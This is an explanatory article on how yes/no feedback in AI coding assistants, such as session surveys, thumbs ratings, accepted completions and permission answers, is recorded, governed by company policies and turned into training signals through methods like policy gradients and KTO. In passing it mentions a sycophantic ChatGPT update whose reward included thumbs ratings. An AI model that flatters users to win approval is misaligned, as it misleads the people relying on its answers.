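# Can yes/no feedback prompts in AI coding assistants train later models?

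## What do coding assistants ask their users, and what does an answer record?

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to write, change and explain software. Many of these assistants also show feedback prompts, which are short questions that the user answers with a click or a key. Anthropic's Claude Code asks "How is Claude doing this session?" ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers. Other products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. The responses seem well suited to training because users have a real task and know roughly what they wanted, but their usefulness depends a good deal on what the product records when a user responds.

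### How an assistant works

Coding assistants take two main forms. The first, completion, works inside the editor. While a developer types, the model predicts the next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing Tab or ignores by continuing to type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that one such model, in the editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day.

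An agent takes a request in plain words, then reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own until it reports the job done. Anthropic describes Claude Code's work as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, in which the agent may chain dozens of actions. A round is one user message and the complete response to it, including any actions. A session is one continuous piece of work with the assistant, often many rounds long. A trajectory is the full record of a session's messages, tool calls and edits.

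In an invented session, an online shop's developer asks an agent to fix a bug that can charge customers twice for shipping if they press the back button at checkout. The agent reads the checkout code and finds that going back adds a second shipping charge to the order. It asks permission to edit the function that totals the order so that it drops every shipping charge after the first. The developer says yes. The agent then asks to wipe and rebuild the local test database before running the tests. The developer says no, because the database holds sample orders that took an afternoon to type in. The agent runs the tests on the existing database, and they pass. It reports that it has fixed the bug, and the developer gives the report a thumbs-up. Ten minutes later, the developer tries an order going to two addresses and sees only one shipping charge when there should be two. When a session survey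 appears, the developer answers "bad".

The edit in that session received a yes, then a thumbs-up, and was then among the things rated "bad", although the edit itself had not changed.

### How a later version is made

A new model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text, including code, by training on a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI bases the scores on several signals, including whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

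The score is the reward, a number that training assigns to an output and tries to increase. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. It is written π(y | x), the probability of output y in situation x. For an agent, x is everything in the session so far, including the files it has read and the results of its commands, and y is the next message, edit or command. Training on rewards shifts these probabilities, so it requires a record of which output, in which situation, received each reward.

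Human verdicts can supply two kinds of preference data. An unpaired record holds an input x, an output y and a label that marks y as good or bad. A paired record holds x and two outputs, and marks which one the person preferred.

### Rating a session

Claude Code's survey asks users to rate the session as a whole. The software vendor Agnost AI lists the answers as bad, fine and good, and the user can also dismiss the question. Anyone who wants to treat it as a yes/no question has to decide how to count "fine". Claude Code shows the survey in a sample of sessions, and users can set the rate as a probability between 0 and 1. The question is in the present tense, so an answer covers the work so far. The shop's developer would probably have chosen "good" if the survey had appeared ten minutes earlier.

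According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, answering or dismissing the survey "records only your rating". The company stores no conversation, input or output with the rating, and calls the survey a simple measure of product satisfaction. Organisations can also have Claude Code export a log of its activity to their own monitoring systems. According to Anthropic, the survey entry in that log includes whether the survey appeared or the user responded, which answer the user chose, and identifiers for the survey and the session. None of these fields describes the agent's work. A "bad" can mean that the code is wrong, that the agent was slow or kept interrupting, or that it solved a problem the developer did not have.

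After the rating, some users see a second question: "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" The choices are "Yes", "No" and "Don't ask again". If the user chooses "Yes", Claude Code uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that the main one started) and the raw session log. It first removes text that matches known access key patterns, but it sends source code as it is. Anthropic keeps the upload for up to six months. If the user chooses "No" or "Don't ask again", Claude Code sends nothing.

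A no to this question is not a judgement of the work. The shop's developer may consider the session a failure worth studying and still decline because the code belongs to an employer. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data never see the question. The ratings that come with a transcript are therefore from people who are free to share their code and willing to do so, and their sessions may not resemble the rest.

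### Rating one response

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges a single response. The buttons are usually under the reply, and the user decides whether and when to press one. Products differ greatly in what they record. Google's *Feedback* covers AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models and building applications with them. Google collects the rating along with the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the model's name and settings, and, when the user rates generated software, the build instructions and the code. OpenAI treats the entire conversation containing the rated response as part of the feedback. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design for the assistant GitLab Duo, adds only the direction of the thumb and the time of the click to the data GitLab already collects on each chat. GitLab planned to compute a "sentiment score" later by combining these with data such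 as the delay before the click, the assistant's response time and its tool calls.

With an agent, it is hard to define "a response". A round may contain thirty actions, and the thumbs buttons appear under its final message. The shop's developer liked a clear report of passing tests. The click doesn't show whether the thumbs-up also covered the edit, which the developer had not yet tried on a two-address order. A thumbs-down would be no easier to interpret, since people give one for a wrong answer, a long-winded one or a refusal. Cline, another coding agent, logs feedback against the task, which fixes the unit but doesn't show which part of the task the user had in mind.

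In a newer Claude Code prompt, the agent can draft a report when a tool keeps failing or the user points out a mistake, and the user decides what to do with it. According to Anthropic, pressing 1 on the card that appears opens the draft for review, pressing 2 twice sends it as written, and pressing 0 dismisses it. Such a card might well appear after the shop's developer complains about the two-address order. A report sent from the card excludes the transcript, but one sent from the review screen includes it unless the user switches it off. The developer may dismiss the card just to get on with fixing the total, so a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that the work was good, or even that the draft was wrong.

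### Choosing between two outputs

Some products show two outputs for the same request and ask for a preference. A user quotes ChatGPT's wording in the forum post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*: "Which response do you prefer?" In AI Studio, Google stores both responses with the vote, which gives it paired preference data directly.

Researchers have also collected votes between two models' code. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension for the editor VS Code that shows two completions from different models, one above the other, and counts the developer's pick as a vote. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the idea to complete tasks done by agents. Users of Arena, a public testing site, asked for a website, two anonymous models each built one, and the users voted for the one they preferred. The dataset has 6,858 comparisons, each with the request, the steps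 each model took, both websites and the vote. It excludes ties and includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the sites, which is far more attention than developers give a completion.

A vote records only which of two outputs the user preferred, so the losing output may be good and the winner may be useless. In the forum post *Stupid Feature*, another ChatGPT user complains of two answers that differed in little more than a capital letter, and of other pairs in which both answers were wrong. Dropping ties helps with the first complaint but not the second. If the agent had offered the shop's developer two fixes that both undercharged two-address orders, the record would still show a preferred fix.

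### Accepting code and permitting actions

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives on purpose, such as a session rating, a thumbs up or down, or a vote. Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from the user's actions, such as keeping, editing or reverting code, or from their next message. Accepting a completion is closer to implicit feedback because, although the developer presses Tab deliberately, they do it to get the code rather than to rate it.

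As users type, coding assistants constantly offer suggestions of a few words or lines for them to accept or reject. Plenty of context is available for each answer, because the model needed it to make the suggestion. GitHub says the data it may collect from its assistant Copilot includes the outputs that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names and the structure of the repository. A rejection still has several possible causes. The suggestion may be wrong, or it may appear too late. *Copilot Arena* found that users became less likely to accept either of two completions the longer the pair took to appear. Jackson and colleagues also point out that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge could not tell what the developer was about to do, and should have shown nothing.

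Permission questions come before an action, and the answer decides whether it happens. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, and the developer can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for actions of that kind, or "No". The activity log that Anthropic documents records these choices separately. It also marks questions the user closed without answering, and counts them as rejections. The log includes the tool's name, but it includes the command only if the organisation turns on detailed logging. Without detailed logging, the shop developer's "no" would appear as a rejected shell command, with no mention of a database. Even a reader who could see the command would not know that the developer refused it to save an afternoon's typing, since wiping a test database before a test run is often sensible.

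A logged acceptance or rejection may not reflect a decision by the user. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections. Many logged acceptances come from settings and rules, with no person involved at the time.

Users also see these questions less often than they used to. Anthropic has made "auto" the default mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code. In that mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. OpenAI's agent Codex also has an automatic reviewer, and OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a command that lets the user have Codex retry an action the reviewer denied. In either product's automatic mode, the shop's developer might never have been asked to approve the edit.

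### Reading a verdict from the next message

Developers who ignore every feedback prompt still type their next request, which often contains a judgement of the assistant's output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looks for these judgements in messages to an in-house assistant from 372 Google developers, randomly sampled from more than 10,000. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives examples of how to label them. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" is positive because the user is building on the assistant's output. "Shouldn't this handle exceptions?" is negative because the assistant left something out. "Use session-based authentication instead" is neutral because the user had never said which kind of login to build.

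Suppose the shop's developer now writes, "Orders to two addresses need two shipping charges." This could be a complaint about an omission, as in the second example, or a requirement the developer forgot to mention, as in the third. A careful reader could argue for either interpretation using evidence from the trajectory.

### What a rating can do without its transcript

A session rating on its own offers no such material, but many ratings together can help show whether users are happier with one model than another. Suppose a company gives two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and collects 20,000 ratings for each. If 62% of the ratings for the old version and 65% for the new one are "good", the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Moods, slow connections and odd requests affect individual ratings, but they affect both versions about equally and largely cancel out.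 OpenAI uses totals of thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences this way in small trials before a release. The company has to know which model each rating belongs to, which takes some care with a coding agent because a user can switch models mid-session.

Training needs more than a rating. To make an output y less likely in a situation x, the company must be able to compute its probability π(y | x) and lower it, which requires both y and x. A bare rating such as "version 2, bad" contains neither. The developer's "bad" might refer to the edit to the total, the request to wipe the database or the confident report at the end. Because the rating identifies none of these, a model cannot learn from it to avoid all three.

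A transcript partly fills the gap by supplying every prompt x and response y in the session, but it doesn't show which of them led to a bad rating. In principle, a company could also match a rating to a conversation it had stored separately, if both carried the same session identifier. Anthropic says it won't train on the ratings from Claude Code's survey or on the transcripts users share after giving them.

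## Which answers may companies train on, and which do they use?

That promise covers only the survey. A thumbs-down on one of Claude's replies, a bug report typed into Claude Code and the coding session itself fall under other rules, some of which let Anthropic train on what it receives. Other companies have different rules, and they publish much more about what they may do with an answer than about what they actually do with it.

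### Anthropic's rules

For individuals on the Free, Pro and Max plans, the main control is an account setting. Anthropic says that when it is on, it will train new models on the user's data, including Claude Code sessions. Anthropic doesn't train on businesses' code or prompts by default, though a business can choose to supply them, for instance by joining the Development Partner Program.

Feedback has separate rules. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?*, a help article for individuals, that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), that applies even to users who have turned training off. The table shows the rules as of mid-2026.

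| What Anthropic receives | How long it keeps it | May it train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey rating | No period given | No |
| Transcript shared after the survey | Up to 6 months | No |
| Thumbs rating, with its conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes, even with training off |
| Report sent with the /feedback command | 5 years | Yes, on a plain reading of the terms |
| Individual's session, training on | 5 years | Yes |
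| Individual's session, training off | 30 days | No, except after a safety flag |
| Business session | 30 days as standard | No, unless the customer supplies it |

The /feedback entry is less certain than the others. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that it may use these reports to improve its products and services, but doesn't mention training. But under the Consumer Terms, ideas, suggestions and ratings count as feedback, which Anthropic may use however it chooses.

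A similar exception applies to business customers. Anthropic says in the business version of *Is my data used for model training?*, current in August 2026, that it may train on chats and coding sessions when someone reports a bug or clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. An employee can therefore make an otherwise excluded conversation available for training, unless the company's account owner has turned ratings off.

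A company that keeps data for a long time isn't necessarily training on it. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company may keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention arrangement.

Anthropic's rules on feedback used to be stricter. Until late August 2025, the company told users that "we will not train generative models using your feedback from Claude Code". It kept feedback transcripts for only 30 days because they might be sensitive. On August 28 it announced the new setting for individuals. Anthropic's *Data policies*, which followed that autumn, omitted the promise about feedback and set a five-year retention period for reports. The passage about the survey was added later, by May 2026.

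Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the August change as a choice for users that would help future models improve at coding and help the company detect harmful content. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if the user enabled it, but after the change it could do so unless the user disabled it. Both descriptions are accurate, although existing users had to choose a setting by October 8 to keep using Claude.

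The exception for feedback has remained in place since then. A side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas shows one small change between Anthropic's privacy policies of January and July 2026. Anthropic changed "will store" to "may store" in its statement about keeping the conversation around a rating.

### Does answering the survey undo an opt-out?

If rating a reply overrides the training setting, a user might expect rating a session to do the same. A blogger who had opted out of training argued this in September 2025, in *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*. The blogger pressed 0 to dismiss the survey and, for about two seconds, saw a message thanking them for the feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's models. The blogger concluded that even dismissing the survey might let Anthropic train on the session, and that ignoring the question was safest.

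The suspicion was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's terms define feedback to include "rating an Output in response to an Input", which a session rating at least resembles, and its data policies that autumn didn't mention the survey. Anthropic has since said that responding to the survey, which includes dismissing it, doesn't affect the user's training preference, and neither does sharing a transcript afterwards. Under its current rules, the survey doesn't override an opt-out.

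The assurance doesn't protect a session either. If the developer from the online shop has training switched on, Anthropic may train on the session however they answer the survey. The assurance also comes from product documentation, which Anthropic can rewrite more easily than a contract. In 2025, it removed an earlier assurance about Claude Code feedback from the same documentation.

### How the other companies' rules differ

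GitHub made a change much like Anthropic's. It said that from April 24, 2026, it would train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opted out. The data includes accepted or modified suggestions, chat use and thumbs ratings. GitHub excludes Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and enterprise-owned repositories. Users who had refused an earlier data-collection setting kept that choice. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, opting out stops collection "from that point forward". GitHub may share the data with companies in its corporate family, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

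GitHub counts thumbs ratings as interaction data and says the programme uses none from people who have opted out. A Copilot user who has opted out of training can therefore rate an answer without reversing that choice. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a rating can reverse the opt-out for that conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, allows the company to train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out.

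OpenAI's rule for individuals covers Codex as well as ChatGPT. Codex also has its own control for training on "full environments". Opting out in ChatGPT's settings or the privacy portal doesn't change it, so a user who wants to keep all their Codex work out of training has to check both. Thumbs may matter less in Codex than in ChatGPT, since one user asks OpenAI to add them in a *Feature Request* on its forum. OpenAI doesn't train on business or API data by default, but organisations can opt in to sharing feedback, test data, or inputs and outputs.

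Google's rules vary by product. For Gemini in Android Studio, Google's editor for building phone apps, *Data and privacy* states that Google may train Gemini on thumbs signals and on code that an individual user enters in the chat. If the user also lets the assistant read the surrounding project, Google may use that code to improve its machine learning technologies. The *Gemini Privacy Notice* adds that human reviewers may read prompts, outputs and feedback. In mid-2025 ipsum2, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted similar terms for Gemini Code Assist for individuals, which also covered the user's code edits.

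Cursor controls training on customer data through a single setting called Privacy Mode. When it is on, Cursor doesn't train on that data, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is off, the company may store and train on prompts, code and "editor actions", a phrase broad enough to cover accepting or rejecting a suggestion. In November 2026, Cursor's *Privacy and data* described Privacy Mode as on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

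### What the companies say they do

Almost all of these rules permit training but don't require it. A company that "may" train on a thumbs-down might do so regularly or never, and only a few public statements describe what companies actually do.

GitHub says it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees in the year before its March 2026 announcement. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. It planned to add data from GitHub employees next. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves by training further on people's conversations, and its 2025 account of a sycophantic update describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the reward.

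The broadest statement about training a coding agent is also the least formal. It comes from the forum thread *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events*, where a Cursor user proposed that the company learn from moments when users correct the agent. Someone replied that much of this already happens, and that "we" look for signs that the user was ultimately happy, in accepts, rejects, follow-up behaviour and explicit feedback, and use them in training and in evals (tests of a model's abilities). The "we" suggests a Cursor employee, but nothing else in the reply confirms this. Jackson and colleagues give firmer support for part of this claim, describing how Cursor trains its completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

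None of these statements gives the number of answers involved or their weight relative to other training data. The policies also don't specify what "training on feedback" means. A company might use the yes or no itself as a label, to make the model more or less likely to produce that output. Or it might treat the click as permission to use the conversation, ignore the answer, and have an expert write a better reply for the next model to imitate. Both uses would fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, but a model would learn from the user's yes or no only in the first case.

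### Whose work is missing

These rules also determine whose sessions a company can learn from. GitHub excludes its business plans from training altogether, Anthropic and OpenAI exclude theirs by default, and Cursor turns on Privacy Mode by default for teams. Some employers also keep their staff's sessions out of training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through a Business or Enterprise licence, or through a personal plan with prior written approval and training turned off.

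Excluding business plans and people who opt out can greatly reduce the share of professional work in the training data. In a hypothetical example, employees account for 700 of every 1,000 sessions, and students and hobbyists for the other 300. If 600 of the employee sessions run on excluded business plans, and a third of the remaining sessions in each group come from people who have opted out, about 67 employee sessions and 200 others are left. Professional work is then 25% of the training sample, though it is 70% of use. The companies don't publish the opt-out rates needed to calculate the real shares.

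If the online shop pays for a business plan, the double shipping charge, the refusal to rebuild the database and the complaint about two-address orders all stay out of training by default. Training data could then lack problems like these, which depend on how a particular business works and are probably less common in hobby projects. But many coding mistakes, such as a function that crashes on an empty list, are the same in a bank's software and a student's game.

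Companies can still collect some professional work. Microsoft's employees are professional developers, but they work in one corporate group with its own tools and habits. Anthropic's partner programme brings in organisations willing to share their code. Its thumbs exception also brings in business conversations, but only those that somebody chose to rate or report, which biases the data towards people who give feedback.

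### What one click can send

The privacy objection is that clicking a small button may send the company a great deal of code. An agent's transcript contains the user's messages, the files the agent opened and the output of the commands it ran. When someone sends a report with /feedback, Anthropic receives the full conversation history, including code. In the shop's case, that would include the checkout code and the test results, but not files the agent never opened. The transcript of a long session could contain nearly all of a small project.

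Vincent (2026), in *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, describes a user who starts Claude Code in a documents folder and asks for a note-taking app. The agent reads the existing notes to see how they look, and one of them is a medical record. Vincent argues that a user with training switched on could be contributing an entire repository, or even a whole file system. GitHub says it doesn't train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning as stored on its servers, but it may train on code from a private repository that Copilot processes while the user is working.

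Some users find the controls confusing. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth describes moving from a ChatGPT team plan to an individual one with training switched off, noticing thumbs buttons that hadn't been there before, and wondering whether their presence meant that OpenAI was training on the conversations. Under OpenAI's policy, clicking a button can allow training on a conversation, but the button's presence doesn't. Even Martisiute (2026), who wrote *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, admits to having allowed training by accident. These anecdotes can't show how common such confusion is.

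The companies answer that they clean the data they collect and that users can refuse. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, detaches feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. GitHub describes filters for sensitive data and removes identifying details when possible, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. These measures help protect names and passwords, but they do less for an employer worried about its code, because a secret pricing rule contains no personal data and would pass through a filter that looks for personal data.

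Deletion is a weaker safeguard for coding agents than for chatbots. Anthropic promised in August 2025 that it would not use deleted conversations for future training. But in January 2026, Vincent found no way for individual users of Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI to delete a single transcript from the companies' servers. With Claude Code or Codex, someone who had exposed a secret could close the account, or turn training off and wait out the 30 days. Anthropic has since documented a way to delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user who checked OpenAI's documentation reports finding a way to archive Codex threads but none to delete them. Vincent expects the companies to act in good faith but still advises nearly everyone to opt out until the companies offer better controls.

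### Transcripts as unpaid labour

Vincent also objects on economic grounds, and would even if every secret were safe. A chatbot company has trouble telling whether a user left satisfied, because few people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and someone who stops typing may have found the answer or given up. With a coding agent, though, the user describes what the program should do, the agent writes it and runs tests, and the user tries the result and reports what failed. The transcript then contains the request, the files, the code and a good deal of evidence about whether the code worked. Vincent calls this "data labor" because users, while doing their own work, produce the kind of labelled examples that a company would otherwise have to pay for.

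Users receive little for their data beyond cheap access, and may be helping to train their own replacements. Removing names wouldn't address that concern, because the model could still learn how a person approaches problems and makes decisions. Vincent suggests that companies may already be paying for some of the data through lower subscription prices. If they charge less for subscriptions than for equivalent API use partly to obtain data, the difference would roughly indicate what the data is worth.

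Subscription discounts would give only a very rough idea of what the data is worth, because companies also use them to win customers. Not every transcript is valuable, either. Vincent concedes that an agent may write bad tests that the user never reads, and passing them is weak evidence that the code works. GitHub's experience with Microsoft employees is evidence that interaction data can improve a product, but without figures it can't be used to estimate a price. The argument is more persuasive about which data is valuable. If a transcript already shows what failed and how the user fixed it, a thumbs-down at the end adds little, and the company may benefit from the click mainly because it gives permission to use the rest of the transcript.

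Vincent would like users to bargain over that permission together. Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's own machine, for 30 days by default, so a group could remove private material, pool the rest and offer it for sale. The group would have little to sell if the company had already received the same sessions through members' subscriptions. Vincent therefore suggests that members might have to use the API, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on users' data by default, and pay its higher prices until they found a buyer.

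## How can a yes or a no change a model?

Even if a company is allowed to train on a user's yes or no and has saved the output and its context, it still has to turn that answer into a change in the model's probabilities. The best-documented attempts involve completion models, which make one small suggestion at a time and usually get a reaction within seconds.

Suppose the shop's developer returns to the order total and starts rewriting it by hand. The variable `shipping` is a list with one charge for each address. After the developer types `total = subtotal +`, the editor suggests `shipping[0]`, which is the first charge alone. The developer ignores it and types `sum(shipping)`. A company could record that moment in any of these forms:

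| Route | What the record holds | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The surrounding code, `shipping[0]`, −0.25 | Makes `shipping[0]` less likely there, by an amount that depends on the number |
| Unpaired label | The surrounding code, `shipping[0]`, "bad" | Makes `shipping[0]` less likely than it was in a frozen copy of the model |
| Final code | The surrounding code, `sum(shipping)` | Makes `sum(shipping)` more likely |

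A model trained on either of the first two records can learn only that the developer didn't want `shipping[0]`. The last record contains the code the developer wanted, but not the suggestion that failed.

### The answer as a reward

Cursor trains Tab, its completion model, on rewards. To explain the principle, Jackson and colleagues use a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

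0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Showing nothing gets 0, so the model gets the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The sizes of the two rewards set the threshold. For any threshold t, a company can set the reward at 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject, which makes the expected reward p − t, where p is the chance of an accept. A company that wanted fewer interruptions might choose t = 0.5. The suggestion with a 40% chance would then have an expected reward of −0.1, so the model would do better to make no suggestion. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and allows for jumps to other places in the code.

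Nobody gives the model the value of p. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model picks outputs at random according to its current probabilities, and users' reactions supply the rewards. In the standard formula,

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that J rises fastest. R(x, y) is the reward for output y in situation x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely in x. E is an average over the situations users bring and the outputs the model produces. Training on an output makes it more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if its reward was negative.

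In a very simple model, one parameter controls whether the model shows `shipping[0]` or nothing, and it currently does each half the time. With the usual way of turning a parameter into a probability, ∇ log π for showing the suggestion is 0.5. Each accept pushes the parameter up by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and each reject pushes it down by 0.125, so three rejects cancel one accept. If developers accept 40 of 100 showings, the pushes add up to +7.5, and the suggestion becomes more common. If they accept 10, the total is −7.5, and it becomes rarer. A real model uses the same vast set of parameters in every situation, so a rejection in the shop's code also slightly changes what the model suggests in other people's code.

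Cursor's advantage is the number of answers it gets. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, though not all of them lead to a suggestion.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both models received the same requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if developers accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions and passed over 75, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 and pass over 54. On these figures, users gained mainly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

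GitHub got numbers similar to Cursor's with a reward based on another AI model's grades instead of users' acceptance. In November 2025, it released a version of its next-edit model, which predicts changes to existing code as well as additions. This version showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the one it replaced and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The two companies' products are too different to compare directly, but Cursor's figures alone can't establish that users' answers make a better reward than an AI model's grades.

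An open-source team has tried to reproduce Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified editor plug-in that reports "accepted=True" when the user presses Tab and "accepted=False" when the user makes another edit or ten seconds pass. A suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejected even if the user never read it. Each request produces one output and one answer, which ruled out GRPO, a popular training method that compares several outputs for the same input. The team instead used a version of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the model.

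RLinf didn't have enough real users, so an AI judge scored the completions. After training, a small model's average score on a test set rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a model about twenty times its size scored 6.5. This is good evidence that the training loop works, but weak evidence of how well it would work with real accepts and rejects.

The same answers can instead train a filter, leaving the completion model unchanged. The filter estimates the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, and the editor hides the suggestion if that chance is too low. Jackson and colleagues cite an analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022, with eleven inputs and a cut-off of 15%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a similar approach at JetBrains, which makes code editors. JetBrains users accept about 30% of the completions they see,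 which leaves many that a filter could remove. Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

### The answer as an unpaired label

A company that can't release a new model every two hours may still have months of stored accepts and rejects. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, can train on a collection like that, because it needs only an input, an output and a label of good or bad. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, as

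L = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

where

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over the stored examples, and v is the value of one example. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training began. The quantity r compares the two, and is 0 if the output is as likely as before, positive if it is more likely and negative if it is less likely. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples count, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own outputs, which measures how far the model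 has moved from the frozen copy overall.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0. With both weights at 1, every example has a value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. Suppose another developer accepted `sum(shipping)`. Training can reduce the loss on that yes by raising r. At r = 5, the value is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.38. For the no to `shipping[0]`, the sign reverses, so lowering r to −5 reduces the loss by the same amount.

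The reference point matters when training changes the model indiscriminately. Suppose training made every short arithmetic expression more likely, whatever the surrounding code. Then r would rise for `sum(shipping)`, but z₀ would rise too. If both reached 5, the value would be 0.5, the same as at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ with little computation by pairing each situation in a small batch with the output from a different one and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. When they removed z₀, the model scored 3.6 points lower on one reasoning benchmark and 4.0 points lower on a mathematics benchmark.

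An example has the most influence when r is close to z₀, because σ flattens out at both ends. With β at 0.1 and r 50 away from z₀, the example's influence drops to less than a thirtieth of the maximum. This helps with accidental clicks. If training on thousands of other examples has made an accepted output far less likely, the accept may well have been a mistake, and KTO largely ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

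Completion logs usually contain more noes than yeses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights for good examples (λ_D) and bad examples (λ_U) so that the total weight of the good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. At JetBrains' acceptance rate, 10,000 suggestions would give about 3,000 accepts and 7,000 rejects. If each reject has a weight of 1, each accept should have a weight between about 2.3 and 3.5.

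The best-known alternative, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, needs pairs of outputs, a winner and a loser. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are the values of r for the winning and losing outputs. The rejected `shipping[0]` could supply r_l, but a log of single answers contains no winning output to pair with it. *Mellum* (2025) describes a JetBrains completion model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and reports that the two stages improved the model's suggestions and reduced unneeded code. The makers of the code editor Zed were testing DPO in March 2026 as a way to give users more of what they like and less of what they don't. Their announcement, *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, doesn't explain where the second output in each pair would come from.

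KTO did about as well as DPO or better in most of the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, even though many of the tests used pairs that the team had split into one good and one bad example. To check whether KTO depended on the pairs, they kept only one output for each prompt in a set of chat conversations, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that KTO did no worse with much less data. In another comparison, KTO scored 53.5 to DPO's 40.0 on grade-school mathematics, but the two were close on a test of writing code, at 30.9 and 30.1. None of these experiments used accepts and rejects from people at work.

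Mercury Edit 2, a next-edit model from Inception, is a deployed example. Kilo, a coding assistant that offers the model, reports that developers accept its edits 48% more often than those of earlier versions, and credits KTO training on human feedback. According to ustack's product directory entry, *Mercury Edit 2*, the training data came from explicit accepts and rejects, and the model is 27% more selective about what it shows. Kilo is promoting a partner's product, and it compares whole versions of the model, so KTO's share of the improvement is unknown.

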